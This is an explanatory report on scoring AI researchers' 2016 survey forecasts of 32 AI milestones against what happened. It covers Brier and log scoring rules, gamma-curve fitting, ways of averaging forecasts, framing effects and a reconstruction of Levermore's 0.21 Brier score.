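# Scoring AI researchers' surveyed milestone forecasts against what happened

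## What were the researchers asked, and what does it mean to score their answers?

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI is a recurring survey of machine-learning researchers about what AI will be able to do, when, and with what consequences. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, first ran it in 2016 and has repeated it three times. The questions range from the chance of human extinction to when AI will be able to fold laundry, and it is the answers about narrow tasks like laundry that can be used to test the forecasters. In 2016 researchers gave probabilities and dates for 32 narrow tasks, which this report calls milestones. Many of those dates were only a few years away, so enough time has passed to compare the answers with events. Scoring a forecast means turning that comparison into a number, which is small if the researcher put a high probability on what then happened and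 large otherwise.

For the first round, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues wrote to 1,634 people who had published at the 2015 NIPS and ICML conferences, two of the main venues in the field, and 352 replied in May and June 2016 (*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, 2017). The 2022 round drew 738 authors from the same two conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports that the organisers expanded the survey to six venues in October 2023 and got 2,778 responses. AI Impacts counts 1,580 respondents for 2024.

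The questions have hardly changed. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods notes that this lets the organisers track shifts in opinion. The 2023 questionnaire had grown to 39 tasks and still included every task from 2016, whether or not the organisers thought AI had already managed it. Only the 2016 round's ten-year forecasts have come due.

### The tasks, and the word "feasible"

AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) gives the full wording of all 32 milestones. Each respondent got four of them at random, so each milestone has answers from 24 to 52 people.

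The survey's milestone questions are more specific than the short labels in the paper's charts. "Fold laundry" is short for "Fold laundry as well and as fast as the median human clothing store employee". The Python milestone requires a system to "Write concise, efficient, human-readable Python code to implement simple algorithms like quicksort", given only a specification of a sorted list and some examples of lists going through the sort. The Go milestone requires a system to beat the best players after training on no more games than those players have played. AI had not done this, although DeepMind's AlphaGo had beaten the champion Lee Sedol a couple of months before the survey. According to a note in the question, AlphaGo had played perhaps a hundred million practice games against itself, while Lee had played perhaps 50,000 games in his lifetime.

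The survey asked respondents to estimate when each task would become feasible. It defined a task as feasible once "one of the best resourced labs could implement it in less than a year" if the lab chose to, and told respondents to ignore whether any lab would choose to.

A milestone can become feasible without any announcement. If a lab demonstrates a laundry-folding robot after eight months' work, the task was already feasible eight months before the demonstration, and possibly well before that. If no lab demonstrates one, the task may still be feasible, because the labs with the money may not have been interested. Perhaps few of the best-resourced labs have spent a year on Angry Birds, for example, which is another of the 32 milestones. A demonstration therefore gives the latest date at which a milestone could have become feasible, but the lack of one is little evidence either way. Without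 a demonstration, judges have to estimate whether the milestone is feasible, and they can disagree.

The survey put its question about dates in two ways, and each respondent saw only one of them. In the fixed-probabilities framing, people gave three numbers of years: how long it would take for the chance that labs could do the task to reach 10%, then 50%, then 90%. In the fixed-years framing, they gave the probability that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. (The 2017 paper has 25 years as the middle date. The question text and the table of answers that AI Impacts published both have 20.)

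For laundry, the median answers were 55%, 95% and 99% in the fixed-years framing, and 2, 5.5 and 10 years in the fixed-probabilities framing. The medians therefore put the chance of reaching the milestone within ten years of the survey at 55% in the first framing and 90% in the second. The fixed-probabilities framing also gave higher chances in most of the survey.

### Why one forecast cannot be wrong

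The combined 2016 forecast gave AI a 50% chance of writing a good high-school history essay within 9.6 years, or by around the start of 2026. Neither outcome would contradict this forecast, because it allows equally for the essay coming before or after that date. The paper's abstract leaves out the 50% and gives only "by 2026", which makes the forecast look like a claim that events could refute. Even for a forecast of 80% or 95%, one surprise doesn't prove the forecast was bad, because unlikely things happen. A single event can contradict only a forecast of 0% or 100%.

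A pile of such forecasts is another matter. Suppose a researcher gives each of ten milestones a 50% chance. About five should come in. If all ten do, or none, then either the probabilities were badly off or the researcher has hit a 1-in-512 fluke. (That figure treats the milestones as independent, which they aren't quite. One advance in language modelling can bring translation, essays and Python code within reach together, so lopsided results are less damning than the arithmetic suggests.)

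In the fixed-years framing, the median ten-year probabilities for all 32 milestones add up to 12.9, by this report's calculation from AI Impacts' table. If those medians are treated as one forecaster's probabilities, about 13 of the 32 milestones should have become feasible by the middle of 2026. This expected count is the same whether or not the milestones are independent, but the uncertainty around it depends on how they are correlated.

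Grace and colleagues noted in the 2017 paper that so many milestones were forecast to happen within a decade that events would provide evidence about the reliability of individual experts. That looks optimistic, because each person forecast only four milestones, too few to separate a good forecaster from a lucky one. The scores are much more informative about the group.

### Calibration and discrimination

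A forecast can correctly predict that 13 milestones will be met and still be bad, because the 13 that are met may be ones it rated unlikely. A good set of probabilities should therefore get the total right and give higher probabilities to the milestones that are met.

In a hypothetical example, labs reach five of ten milestones. Ada had given each of the ten a 50% chance. Ben had given a 40% chance to each of the five that labs reached and 10% to each of the other five.

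Ada has perfect calibration, which means that her stated probabilities match how often the events occur. She gave every milestone a 50% chance, and half of them happened. But her forecasts don't help anyone who wants to know which milestones to expect first, because they lack discrimination, which means giving higher probabilities to the events that occur than to those that don't. Ben has perfect discrimination, since he gave every milestone that labs reached a higher probability than any they missed, though his calibration is poor. Every milestone he called 40% likely happened, and his probabilities added up to 2.5 milestones when labs actually reached five.

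To say which of them forecast better, we need a scoring rule, which fixes how to weigh one virtue against the other.

### The Brier score and the log score

Write $p_i$ for the probability a forecaster gave to milestone $i$ being feasible by the horizon, and $o_i$ for the outcome: 1 if it was, 0 if it wasn't. The Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, is the mean squared gap between the two over $N$ milestones:

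$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

The log score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to whatever happened, again averaged:

$$\text{Log} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[o_i \ln p_i + (1-o_i)\ln(1-p_i)\big]$$

In the second formula, one of the two terms is multiplied by zero for each milestone, so the score is $-\ln p$ if labs reached the milestone and $-\ln(1-p)$ if they didn't. Lower is better on both scores, and zero is perfect.

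Take the laundry milestone and three respondents who gave it 10%, 50% and 90% within ten years. If it was feasible in time, the first of them has a Brier score of $(0.1-1)^2 = 0.81$ and a log score of $-\ln 0.1 = 2.303$. The other cases work the same way:

| Stated probability | Brier, if feasible in time | Brier, if not | Log, if feasible in time | Log, if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 | 2.303 | 0.105 |
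| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.105 | 2.303 |

As the middle row shows, anyone can get 0.25 on the Brier score, or 0.693 on the log score, by answering 50% to every question. A forecaster who scores worse than that would have done better to give 50% every time.

Ada gave every milestone 50%, so her Brier score is 0.25 and her log score is 0.693. Ben's Brier score is the average of 0.36 (for the five milestones labs reached) and 0.01 (for the five they missed), which is 0.185. His log score is 0.511. Both scores are better than Ada's, even though he is poorly calibrated. If he had given 10% and 1% instead of 40% and 10%, he would still have ranked the milestones perfectly, but his scores would have been 0.405 and 1.156, far worse than Ada's.

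The trade is exact for the Brier score. Sort the forecasts into groups that share a stated probability $p_k$, with $n_k$ forecasts in each group, and write $\bar o_k$ for the fraction of the group that came true and $\bar o$ for the fraction overall. Then

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k (p_k-\bar o_k)^2 \;-\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k(\bar o_k-\bar o)^2 \;+\; \bar o(1-\bar o)$$

The first term measures miscalibration, and the second measures discrimination (statisticians usually call it "resolution"), which lowers the score. The sum is 0 − 0 + 0.25 for Ada and 0.185 − 0.25 + 0.25 for the original Ben.

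The last term depends only on the share of milestones that labs reached, and it peaks at 0.25 when they reach half. If they had reached nine out of ten, it would be 0.09, and a forecaster with no discrimination could score 0.09 by giving every milestone a 90% chance. A raw Brier score therefore means little unless we know what share of the milestones labs reached, and scores for two different sets of milestones aren't directly comparable.

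### Why square the gap?

Averaging the plain gap between probability and outcome, without squaring it, would be simpler but would reward exaggeration. A researcher who believes an event has a 70% chance and says so expects an average gap of 0.42 (0.3 with probability 0.7, and 0.7 with probability 0.3). If she says 100% instead, she expects an average gap of 0.30. Anyone who leans even slightly one way would get the best expected score by claiming certainty.

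A proper scoring rule is one whose expected value is best when forecasters state what they believe. The Brier score is proper, and the proof takes two lines. Let a forecaster believe the probability is $q$ and state $p$. Her expected score is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

She can't change the second term on the right, and the first is zero only when $p = q$, so answering honestly gives her the lowest expected score.

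The researcher with the 70% belief now expects a score of 0.21 if she reports her honest belief, 0.25 if she reports 50% and 0.30 if she reports 100%. The log score is also proper, because setting the derivative of $-q\ln p-(1-q)\ln(1-p)$ to zero again gives $p=q$.

Both rules reward honesty, then, and they part company over confident mistakes. The Brier score for one milestone can never exceed 1. The log score has no ceiling. Consider someone who says a milestone will be feasible in time and is wrong:

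| Probability given to the milestone | Brier score for the miss | Log score for the miss |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.810 | 2.303 |
| 99% | 0.980 | 4.605 |
| 99.9% | 0.998 | 6.908 |
| 100% | 1 | infinite |

Raising the confidence of a wrong forecast from 90% to 99% increases the Brier penalty by about a fifth and doubles the log penalty. Above 99.9%, the Brier penalty barely rises, while the log penalty rises by 2.3 each time the probability given to the actual outcome falls by a factor of ten.

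This matters for the survey because some of its answers are very confident. The median ten-year probability for AI writing a *New York Times* bestseller was 1%. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) found that in the 2023 round, more than a quarter of those asked about retail sales jobs gave a 100% chance that AI could fully automate the work within 50 years. A single 100% forecast that turns out wrong gets an infinite log score, which makes the average infinite too, however good the other forecasts are.

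The argument for the log score is that going from 99% to 99.9% cuts the odds of being wrong by a factor of ten, so a forecaster who claims that much certainty should be penalised more if wrong. Adamczewski prefers a logarithmic measure for a related task, fitting curves to the answers, for much the same reason. But it seems unlikely that survey respondents have weighed 99% against 99.9%, or that "100" in a text box always means they would bet everything. The Brier score therefore looks safer for individual answers. The log score is a useful second measure for group averages, because averaging mostly removes the zeros and hundreds.

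### Best guesses in text boxes

Proper scoring rules work as incentives when forecasters know they will be scored, but the survey respondents didn't know this. The 2016 survey offered a financial reward for finishing the questionnaire, and in 2023 the organisers paid participants 50 dollars, or gave it to charity, to raise the response rate. Neither payment depended on accuracy. The 2016 survey had seven parts, one of which covered the milestones. Its opening page, reproduced in AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout*, estimated twelve minutes for the whole survey and asked for "your current best guesses".

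I would be easy to make too much of this.

The answers were confidential, so researchers had little reason to misstate their beliefs. Carelessness is a more likely problem, and there is some evidence of it. In 2023 the organisers discarded 555 of nearly 18,000 answers because the probabilities fell as the number of years rose, which is impossible. A poor score might therefore reflect a minute or two of thought per milestone, rather than what the researcher would have concluded after an afternoon's thought or with money at stake. AI Impacts itself advises readers to treat the forecasts as rough estimates.

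Respondents gave three numbers per milestone and, as Adamczewski points out, never saw the curves that the survey's authors later fitted to those numbers. Respondents in the fixed-years group stated a probability for ten years but not for five, so any score of their forecasts at five years depends on both the researcher's belief and the analyst's choice of curve.

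## How do three numbers become a forecast that can be scored?

The day someone checks a forecast rarely falls on one of the three points the respondent gave. When Levermore (2023) checked the 32 milestones for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, about 6.5 years had passed since the survey. The definition of "feasible" allows a lab up to a year to build the system, so he compared what labs had publicly shown by then with what researchers had expected within 5.5 years. He used the fixed-probabilities answers, in which only two milestones (laundry and winning the World Series of Poker) have a median answer at exactly 5.5 years. For the other 30, the analyst has to estimate the probability at 5.5 years.

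### One milestone at 5.5 years

The translation milestone requires AI to translate most types of text, in most popular languages, about as well as someone who is fluent in both languages but unskilled at translation. The median answers in the AI Impacts table are 10% at 3 years, 50% at 7 years and 90% at 15 years. They don't include a probability for 5.5 years, so it has to be estimated from them.

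Levermore rounded down to the last point already passed, which gives 10%. This in effect assumes that the probability stays at 10% for four years and then jumps to 50%. He knew rounding down made the researchers look more cautious than they were, and wrote that a better analysis would estimate the whole distribution.

Drawing a straight line between the neighbouring points is an easy improvement. The check date falls 2.5 years into the four years between the 10% and 50% points, so the line gives 10 + 40 × 2.5/4 = 35%.

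The survey's organisers fit a smooth curve instead, from a family called the gamma distribution. Statisticians often use it for waiting times, because it allows no negative values and has a long tail to the right. Its density at time $t$ is

$$f(t)=\frac{t^{k-1}e^{-t/\theta}}{\Gamma(k)\,\theta^{k}}$$

where $\Gamma(k)$ and $\theta^k$ only make the total probability equal one. The scale $\theta$ stretches the curve along the time axis. The shape $k$ determines whether the event is most likely straight away or only after some delay. Adding up the density from zero to $t$ gives the cumulative probability $F(t)$, the chance that the milestone is feasible by then. For a respondent who gave probabilities $p_1, p_2, p_3$ at times $t_1, t_2, t_3$, the least-squares fit is the pair of values $k$ and $\theta$ that makes

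$$\sum_{j=1}^{3}\big(F(t_j)-p_j\big)^2$$

as small as possible.

For the translation medians, by this report's calculation, the best fit has a shape of about 2.8 and a scale of about 2.85 years. It gives 11%, 49% and 91% at the three stated points, and 34.6% at 5.5 years. (The organisers fit a curve to each respondent and not to the medians, so this treats the medians as if one person had given them.)

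| Method | Probability at 5.5 years | Brier, if feasible in time | Brier, if not | Log, if feasible in time | Log, if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rounding down | 10% | 0.810 | 0.010 | 2.303 | 0.105 |
| Straight line | 35% | 0.423 | 0.123 | 1.050 | 0.431 |
| Fitted gamma | 34.6% | 0.428 | 0.120 | 1.061 | 0.425 |

The straight line and the gamma give nearly the same result here. Rounding down almost doubles the Brier score if the milestone was feasible and reduces it to almost zero if it wasn't, so its effect on the overall score depends on how many milestones labs had reached.

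The choice of curve matters more outside the stated points. In the fixed-years framing, the translation medians are 50% at 10 years, 65% at 20 and 94.5% at 50, so a check at 5.5 years has no earlier point to round down to. A straight line from zero on the day of the survey gives 27.5%, and a gamma distribution fitted by least squares gives about a third (again by this report's calculation). There is no strong reason to think either figure is what the respondents believed.

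### When the curve misses the answers

A gamma curve has two adjustable numbers and each respondent supplied three points, so the curve can match any two of them but will match the third only by luck. Adamczewski, who reanalysed the 2023 answers in December 2024, objects that the fitted curve distorts people's beliefs even at the dates where we know exactly what they said. He also points out that earlier analyses never justified choosing a gamma.

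Most of the fits he examined were acceptable. In roughly the worst 15%, though, the curve could run almost exactly through two of the points and miss the third by a long way, and the point it missed was always the 10% or the 90%, never the 50%. In one case a respondent had given a 90% chance by 150 years after the survey, and the fitted curve gave 99.98%. In terms of odds, that is a change from 9 to 1 to about 7,000 to 1, or 777-fold. (The 99.98% is rounded. A 777-fold change corresponds to about 99.986%.)

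Adamczewski blames the squared error. Moving a stated 90% to 99.98% adds about 0.01 to the sum of squares, exactly what it costs to move a stated 50% to 60%. Yet someone who says 90% is leaving a one-in-ten chance of failure, and the curve leaves about one in 7,000. He argues for fitting by log loss instead, which means choosing the curve that minimises

$$-\sum_{j=1}^{3}\big[p_j\ln F(t_j)+(1-p_j)\ln(1-F(t_j))\big]$$

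This is the log score with the respondent's own probability in place of the outcome. By this report's calculation, the penalty, measured as the increase over a perfect fit, is now about 27 times as large for the 90% miss as for the move from 50% to 60%. When he refitted the gamma distributions this way, the extreme misses went away.

A two-parameter curve fitted with log loss still can't pass through all three points. Adamczewski prefers to interpolate with smooth curves that pass through all three exactly. His method is proprietary, but he has published the fitted curves.

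Changing the loss function or the family of curves hardly moved the group forecast, and he got similar results with other standard families, such as the Weibull. He says he doesn't fully understand why the effect is so small, but suggests that most of the original fits were good enough. Averaging must also help, since even in the smallest 2016 group, which has 24 curves, a ten-point error in one curve shifts the result by only 0.4 of a percentage point.

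That reassurance doesn't apply to scoring individuals. Suppose the milestone is not feasible by the date for which the respondent said 90%. Her own answer gets a Brier score of 0.81 and a log score of 2.3, while the curve fitted to it gets 1.00 and 8.9. The fitted curve makes her Brier score somewhat worse and her log score almost four times worse, because it gives her a near-certainty she never expressed. One such case among 50 respondents would add 0.13 to their average log score, which is a lot compared with the 0.693 for always answering 50%.

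The obvious precaution is to use a respondent's stated probability whenever they gave one for the horizon (the number of years between the survey and the check). Everyone in the fixed-years group gave one for ten years.

### From many curves to one

The next step is to combine the respondents. In every round, the organisers averaged the cumulative curves. If $F_i(t)$ is the curve for respondent $i$, the group's probability at time $t$ is

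$$\bar F(t)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}F_i(t)$$

AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) calls this the "aggregate forecast". The headline date for a milestone is the year the averaged curve crosses 50%. For translation, Grace and colleagues put that date at 8 years after the 2016 survey.

Averaging people's dates instead of their probabilities would let a few extreme answers swamp the rest. In 2023, some respondents were asked when there would be a 50% chance that machines could do every occupation. Their median answer was 70 years, but the mean, in Adamczewski's table, was 784,000 years, because Grace and colleagues had recorded answers such as "never" as 100 million years. Averaging probabilities avoids this problem, because "never" adds practically nothing to the chance of success within ten years, whatever large number represents it.

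Another option is to take the median probability at each date, which changes the forecast much more than the choice of curve does. In each of the six 2023 questions that Adamczewski plotted, the median started below the mean and later overtook it, so the group looked more confident, with its expectations concentrated in a shorter period. He uses the median mainly for convenience, because it gives the same curve whether he takes the middle probability for each year or the middle year for each probability. He rates his confidence that it is an improvement as "very low".

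He also considered the geometric mean of the odds, which gives extreme forecasts more weight. If two people say 1% and 10%, the ordinary average is 5.5%. If the first person says 0.1% instead, the average only falls to 5.05%, although that person now thinks the event is ten times less likely. The geometric mean of the odds, converted back to a probability, falls from about 3.2% to 1.0%.

There is a theoretical reason to use the geometric mean of the odds with the log score. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021) pairs most proper scoring rules with a matching way to pool forecasts. The Brier score is matched with the ordinary average, and the log score with logarithmic pooling, which on a yes-or-no question is equivalent to the geometric mean of the odds. But a single answer of 0% makes that mean zero no matter how many others disagree, and plenty of respondents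 answered 0% or 100%. Adamczewski tried replacing the most extreme answers with milder ones first, but the result then depended heavily on the cutoff he chose. The plain average is therefore a reasonable choice for both scores, though not the ideal one for the log score.

### The group scores better than its members

Averaging also changes what the score measures. Adamczewski found that the middle half of the 2023 answers on whether AI could fully automate retail sales jobs by 2043 ranged from 30% to 90%. Two forecasters at the ends of that range would average 60%, a probability neither of them gave.

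| | Brier, if feasible in time | Brier, if not | Log, if feasible in time | Log, if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster who said 30% | 0.49 | 0.09 | 1.204 | 0.357 |
| Forecaster who said 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.105 | 2.303 |
| Average of their two scores | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.655 | 1.330 |
| Score of their average forecast | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.511 | 0.916 |

The average forecast does better than the two people do on average, whatever happens. For the Brier score this is a matter of algebra. With forecasts $p_1$ and $p_2$, average $\bar p$ and outcome $o$,

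$$\frac{(p_1-o)^2+(p_2-o)^2}{2}=(\bar p-o)^2+\left(\frac{p_1-p_2}{2}\right)^2$$

The last term can't be negative, so the Brier score of the average is never worse than the average of the Brier scores. The two are equal only when the forecasters agree. The outcome doesn't appear in that term, which is why the gap in the table is 0.09 in both cases. With more people, the gap is the variance of their forecasts. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) proves the same result for a family of scores that includes the Brier score. The log score of the average is also never worse than the average log score, but the size of that gap depends on the outcome.

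Researchers' forecasting skill can be measured by the score of their pooled forecast or by the score that a researcher picked at random should expect. The more they disagree, the further apart these two scores are, and the researchers in this survey disagree a great deal. A pooled Brier score below 0.25 would beat a forecaster who always says 50%, but it wouldn't show that the typical respondent does. The pooled score matters for deciding whether to consult the survey, while the individual scores, which are likely to be worse, matter for deciding how much to trust one eminent researcher's prediction.

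The median has no such guarantee. If three people say 10%, 10% and 90% and the milestone is feasible in time, the median forecast of 10% has a Brier score of 0.81, which is worse than the three people's average score of 0.54. The mean forecast, about 37%, scores 0.40. The published 2016 table contains medians, so anyone who scores it is scoring the middle answer to each question, not the organisers' averaged forecast. Those medians may not match any one person's answers either, since the middle answers at 10%, 50% and 90% may come from three different people.

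### The same question asked two ways

Even with a perfect curve and an agreed way of averaging, each milestone would have two forecasts, one from each framing. The fixed-years framing usually gives later dates, although in principle both framings measure the same beliefs. For example, one 2016 milestone was composing a song good enough to reach the US Top 40. People asked when the chance would reach 50% said in 10 years, but people asked for the probability within 10 years said 27.5%.

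The pattern persisted in 2023. For AI that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, Grace and colleagues report that the 50% date was 17 years away in the fixed-probabilities framing and 34 years away in the fixed-years framing. Respondents got one framing or the other at random, so differences between the two groups are unlikely to explain a gap that large.

The effect is less uniform among the milestones. In a sample of ten, Levermore counted five with later forecasts in the fixed-years framing, three with no difference and two with earlier forecasts. He seems to have misclassified one of the five. For transcribing speech as well as a typical human, the AI Impacts table gives a 65% chance within 10 years in the fixed-years framing and 50% in the other, so the fixed-years forecast is earlier. Correcting this gives four later, three the same and three earlier.

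That sample understates the effect. In the full table, 24 of the 32 milestones have a median at exactly ten years in both framings. By this report's count, the fixed-years framing gave a lower probability for 15 of them, the same for five and a higher one for four. The gaps are widest for the six milestones where the fixed-probabilities group's median put a 90% chance at ten years. The fixed-years group's medians for those six were between 40% and 70%, with telephone banking at 40%. Some of the smaller differences may be noise, since only about half of a milestone's respondents saw each framing.

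Grace and colleagues found no clear guidance in the forecasting literature on which framing is more accurate, so they gave the two equal weight in 2016 and in later rounds. This is a reasonable hedge because, as with two forecasters, the Brier score of the combined forecast can't be worse than the average of the two separate scores. But it can be much worse than the better one. For the Top 40 song, the fixed-probabilities median scores 0.25 whether or not the milestone was feasible within ten years, while the fixed-years median scores 0.53 if it was and 0.08 if it wasn't. In either case, the difference between framings is much larger than the 0.005 or less that separated the straight line from the gamma curve on the translation milestone, so an analyst who wants to know how well researchers forecast should score the framings separately before combining them.

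## How did the 2016 forecasts score when they were first checked?

Levermore gave the researchers a Brier score of 0.21, a little better than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50% to everything. He first published the score as 0.19 in March 2023, in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, and revised it to 0.21 two days later after changing his mind about two milestones. He concluded that the researchers had done "a fairly good job of forecasting". He also published the table behind the score, so anyone can recalculate it and see which milestones it depends on.

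### The check at 5.5 years

Levermore scored only the fixed-probabilities framing, because the earliest date in the other framing was more than three years away. He used the median answers, which can differ a good deal from the organisers' combined forecast. For example, the median 50% date for answering simple factual questions better than an expert was 5 years after the survey, while Grace and colleagues give 7.2 years in their combined forecast.

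He counted February 2023 as 6.5 years after the survey and then took off the year that the definition of "feasible" allows a lab for building the system. (The survey ran from 3 May to 28 June 2016, so the true gap was nearer 6.7 years. This makes no difference to his score, because none of the median dates falls in the extra couple of months.)

Without the subtraction, three of the rounded forecasts change, and the researchers' score worsens from 0.21 to 0.23 by this report's calculation. Most of that change comes from Angry Birds. The median answers gave AI a 90% chance of mastering the game within 6 years, but it had still not done so.

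Levermore then made an outcome ruling on each milestone, meaning a decision about whether labs had reached it in time. He ruled that they had reached 10 of the 32, and gave a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 15 for the true number. The researchers had expected about 9, by his estimate. He got this by eye, assigning each milestone a rough probability between 5% and 90% and adding them up. (His figures actually sum to 9.35.)

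The table below gives the median answers and his rulings. The "rounded" column applies his rounding rule, which also counts a milestone as 10% if its first date had not yet passed. The second-to-last column is this report's calculation and uses straight lines instead, starting from zero on the day of the survey.

| Milestone | Years to 10%, 50% and 90% | Rounded | Straight line | Reached? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
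| Win the World Series of Poker | 1, 3, 5.5 | 90% | 90% | Yes |
| Beat the best humans at Angry Birds | 2, 4, 6 | 50% | 80% | No |
| Group images of unfamiliar objects | 2, 4.5, 6.5 | 50% | 70% | Yes |
| Beat the best humans at StarCraft II | 2, 5, 10 | 50% | 54% | No |
| Beat novices at half of Atari games after 20 minutes' play | 2, 5, 10 | 50% | 54% | No |
| Learn to sort very long lists | 3, 5, 10 | 50% | 54% | Yes |
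| Answer simple factual questions | 3, 5, 10 | 50% | 54% | Yes |
| Fold laundry | 2, 5.5, 10 | 50% | 50% | No |
| Provide telephone banking | 3, 6, 10 | 10% | 43% | No |
| Write a high-school history essay | 2, 7, 15 | 10% | 38% | No |
| Translate as well as an untrained bilingual | 3, 7, 15 | 10% | 35% | No |
| Beat the best at Go with a human amount of practice | 3.5, 8.5, 19.5 | 10% | 26% | No |
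| Write simple Python code | 3, 10, 20 | 10% | 24% | Yes |
| Recognise an object after seeing one image | 4.5, 8, 20 | 10% | 21% | No |
| Answer questions that have no definite answer | 4, 10, 17.5 | 10% | 20% | Yes |
| Show a filmed scene from a new angle | 5, 10, 20 | 10% | 14% | Yes |
| Transcribe speech | 5, 10, 20 | 10% | 14% | Yes |
| Answer open-ended factual questions | 5, 10, 15 | 10% | 14% | Yes |
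| Explain its moves in computer games | 5, 10, 15 | 10% | 14% | Yes |
| Translate speech after learning from subtitled films | 5, 10, 15 | 10% | 14% | No |
| Read aloud like a voice actor | 5, 10, 15 | 10% | 14% | No |
| Play a random computer game like a novice | 5, 10, 15 | 10% | 14% | No |
| Beat professional testers at all Atari games | 5, 10, 15 | 10% | 14% | No |
| Assemble any LEGO set | 5, 10, 15 | 10% | 14% | No |
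| Win a 5 km city race on two legs | 5, 10, 20 | 10% | 14% | No |
| Compose a Top 40 song | 5, 10, 20 | 10% | 14% | No |
| Imitate a particular singer's new song | 5, 10, 20 | 10% | 14% | No |
| Work out the physical laws of a virtual world | 5, 10, 20 | 10% | 14% | No |
| Translate a newly discovered language | 10, 20, 50 | 10% | 5.5% | No |
| Prove publishable theorems | 10, 50, 90 | 10% | 5.5% | No |
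| Write a *New York Times* bestseller | 10, 30, 50 | 10% | 5.5% | No |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam maths contest | 15, 35, 55 | 10% | 3.7% | No |

Levermore acknowledged several weaknesses in this exercise. Some of the rulings were subjective. He counted only what labs had disclosed, with no allowance for undisclosed work, so the count of 10 is probably too low. He also had no evidence that people who are good at forecasting the next five years are good at forecasting the next forty, and most readers of the survey care about the forty-year forecasts. He described the piece as a blog post, written quickly and without the organisation's usual checking. He thought the result should move a sceptic slightly towards the researchers' timelines, and it seems too weak to justify a larger shift.

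### Six surprises make up most of the score

Only three different probabilities appear in the rounded column, so the score is easy to rebuild:

| Rounded forecast | Milestones | Reached | Share reached | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24 | 6 | 25% | 6 × 0.81 + 18 × 0.01 = 5.04 |
| 50% | 7 | 3 | 43% | 7 × 0.25 = 1.75 |
| 90% | 1 | 1 | 100% | 1 × 0.01 = 0.01 |
| All | 32 | 10 | 31% | 6.80 |

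Dividing 6.80 by 32 gives 0.2125, which matches his published figure.

The six milestones that labs reached despite a 10% forecast account for 4.86 of the 6.80, or 71%. They are writing simple Python code, transcribing speech, answering open-ended factual questions, answering questions that have no definite answer, explaining moves in computer games, and showing a filmed scene from a new angle. (Levermore labels the last one "Generate video from a photograph", but AI Impacts asked respondents about turning a short video into a 3D model good enough to film from a different position.) Each of the six adds 0.81, while each of the 18 other milestones with a 10% forecast, which labs did not reach, adds 0.01. Reversing the ruling on any one of these 24 moves the overall score by 0.025, two-thirds of the gap between 0.2125 and 0.25.

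Each of the seven 50% forecasts gets a Brier score of 0.25 whether or not labs reached the milestone, so for more than a fifth of the milestones, the score doesn't measure accuracy. These forecasts are still useful for checking calibration. Labs reached three of the seven milestones, which is as close to half as possible.

### Splitting the score into three parts

Murphy's decomposition, which the meteorologist Allan Murphy published in 1973, splits a Brier score into miscalibration, discrimination and a term for the outcomes themselves. Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy’s Brier score decomposition* shows that the first two terms are each a difference between two ordinary Brier scores and that the third is itself a Brier score, which makes it much easier to see what the terms mean. The calculation takes three sets of forecasts for the same milestones.

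The first set contains the probabilities the forecaster gave. The second recalibrates them by replacing each one with the share of milestones in its group that labs actually reached. The third gives every milestone the overall share, here 10 out of 32.

| Forecasts | The 24 | The 7 | The 1 | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As given, after rounding | 10% | 50% | 90% | 0.2125 |
| Recalibrated | 25% | 43% | 100% | 0.1942 |
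| Overall share | 31% | 31% | 31% | 0.2148 |

By this report's calculation:

- The calibration error is 0.2125 − 0.1942 = 0.018. This is how much the researchers lost by stating the wrong numbers for their three groups.
- The discrimination is 0.2148 − 0.1942 = 0.021. This is how much anyone could gain from knowing which group each milestone was in.
- The outcome variance, $\bar o(1-\bar o)$, is 0.215. This is the score of someone who knew that labs would reach 31% of the milestones but had no idea which.

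Putting these together gives 0.018 − 0.021 + 0.215, which is 0.2125 before rounding. The miscalibration cancels nearly all of the benefit from discrimination.

The first two numbers are both unreliable. *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments* (Merkle and Hartman, 2018) points out that the method needs forecasts grouped into a limited number of values. Levermore's rounding provides the groups, but one of them contains a single milestone, the World Series of Poker, which supplies over 70% of the discrimination. If we score only the other 31 milestones, discrimination falls from 0.021 to 0.006, while the calibration error hardly changes.

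The calibration error has the opposite problem, because even a perfect forecaster would show some. Ferro and Fricker (2012) note that the standard decomposition overestimates calibration error and underestimates outcome variance, while its estimate of discrimination can be off in either direction. The groups here are small, and in a group of one milestone the share reached is either 0% or 100%, so a forecast of 90% can't match it even if 90% was the correct probability. If the rounded probabilities had been exactly right and the milestones independent, the expected calibration error would still have been 0.013 by this report's calculation, not much below the researchers' 0.018.

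For the same reason, 0.194 is not a reliable estimate of the score the researchers could have had with better-chosen probabilities. The recalibrated probabilities were chosen using the outcomes and then scored on those same outcomes. *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* warns that this makes the score achievable through recalibration look too good.

### Did rounding down hurt the researchers?

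Levermore thought rounding down had unfairly penalised the forecasts. A somewhat garbled footnote seems to attribute 5–10% of the Brier score to this and another simplification combined. If so, a more careful method should lower the score from 0.21 to about 0.19 or 0.20.

Rounding the probabilities did not worsen the researchers' Brier score and, if anything, slightly improved it. The straight-line probabilities in the long table give a Brier score (the average squared error) of 0.216, slightly worse than the 0.2125 from the rounded ones. At the full 6.5 years, with each forecast held at 90% once its 90% date has passed, the straight-line score is 0.221.

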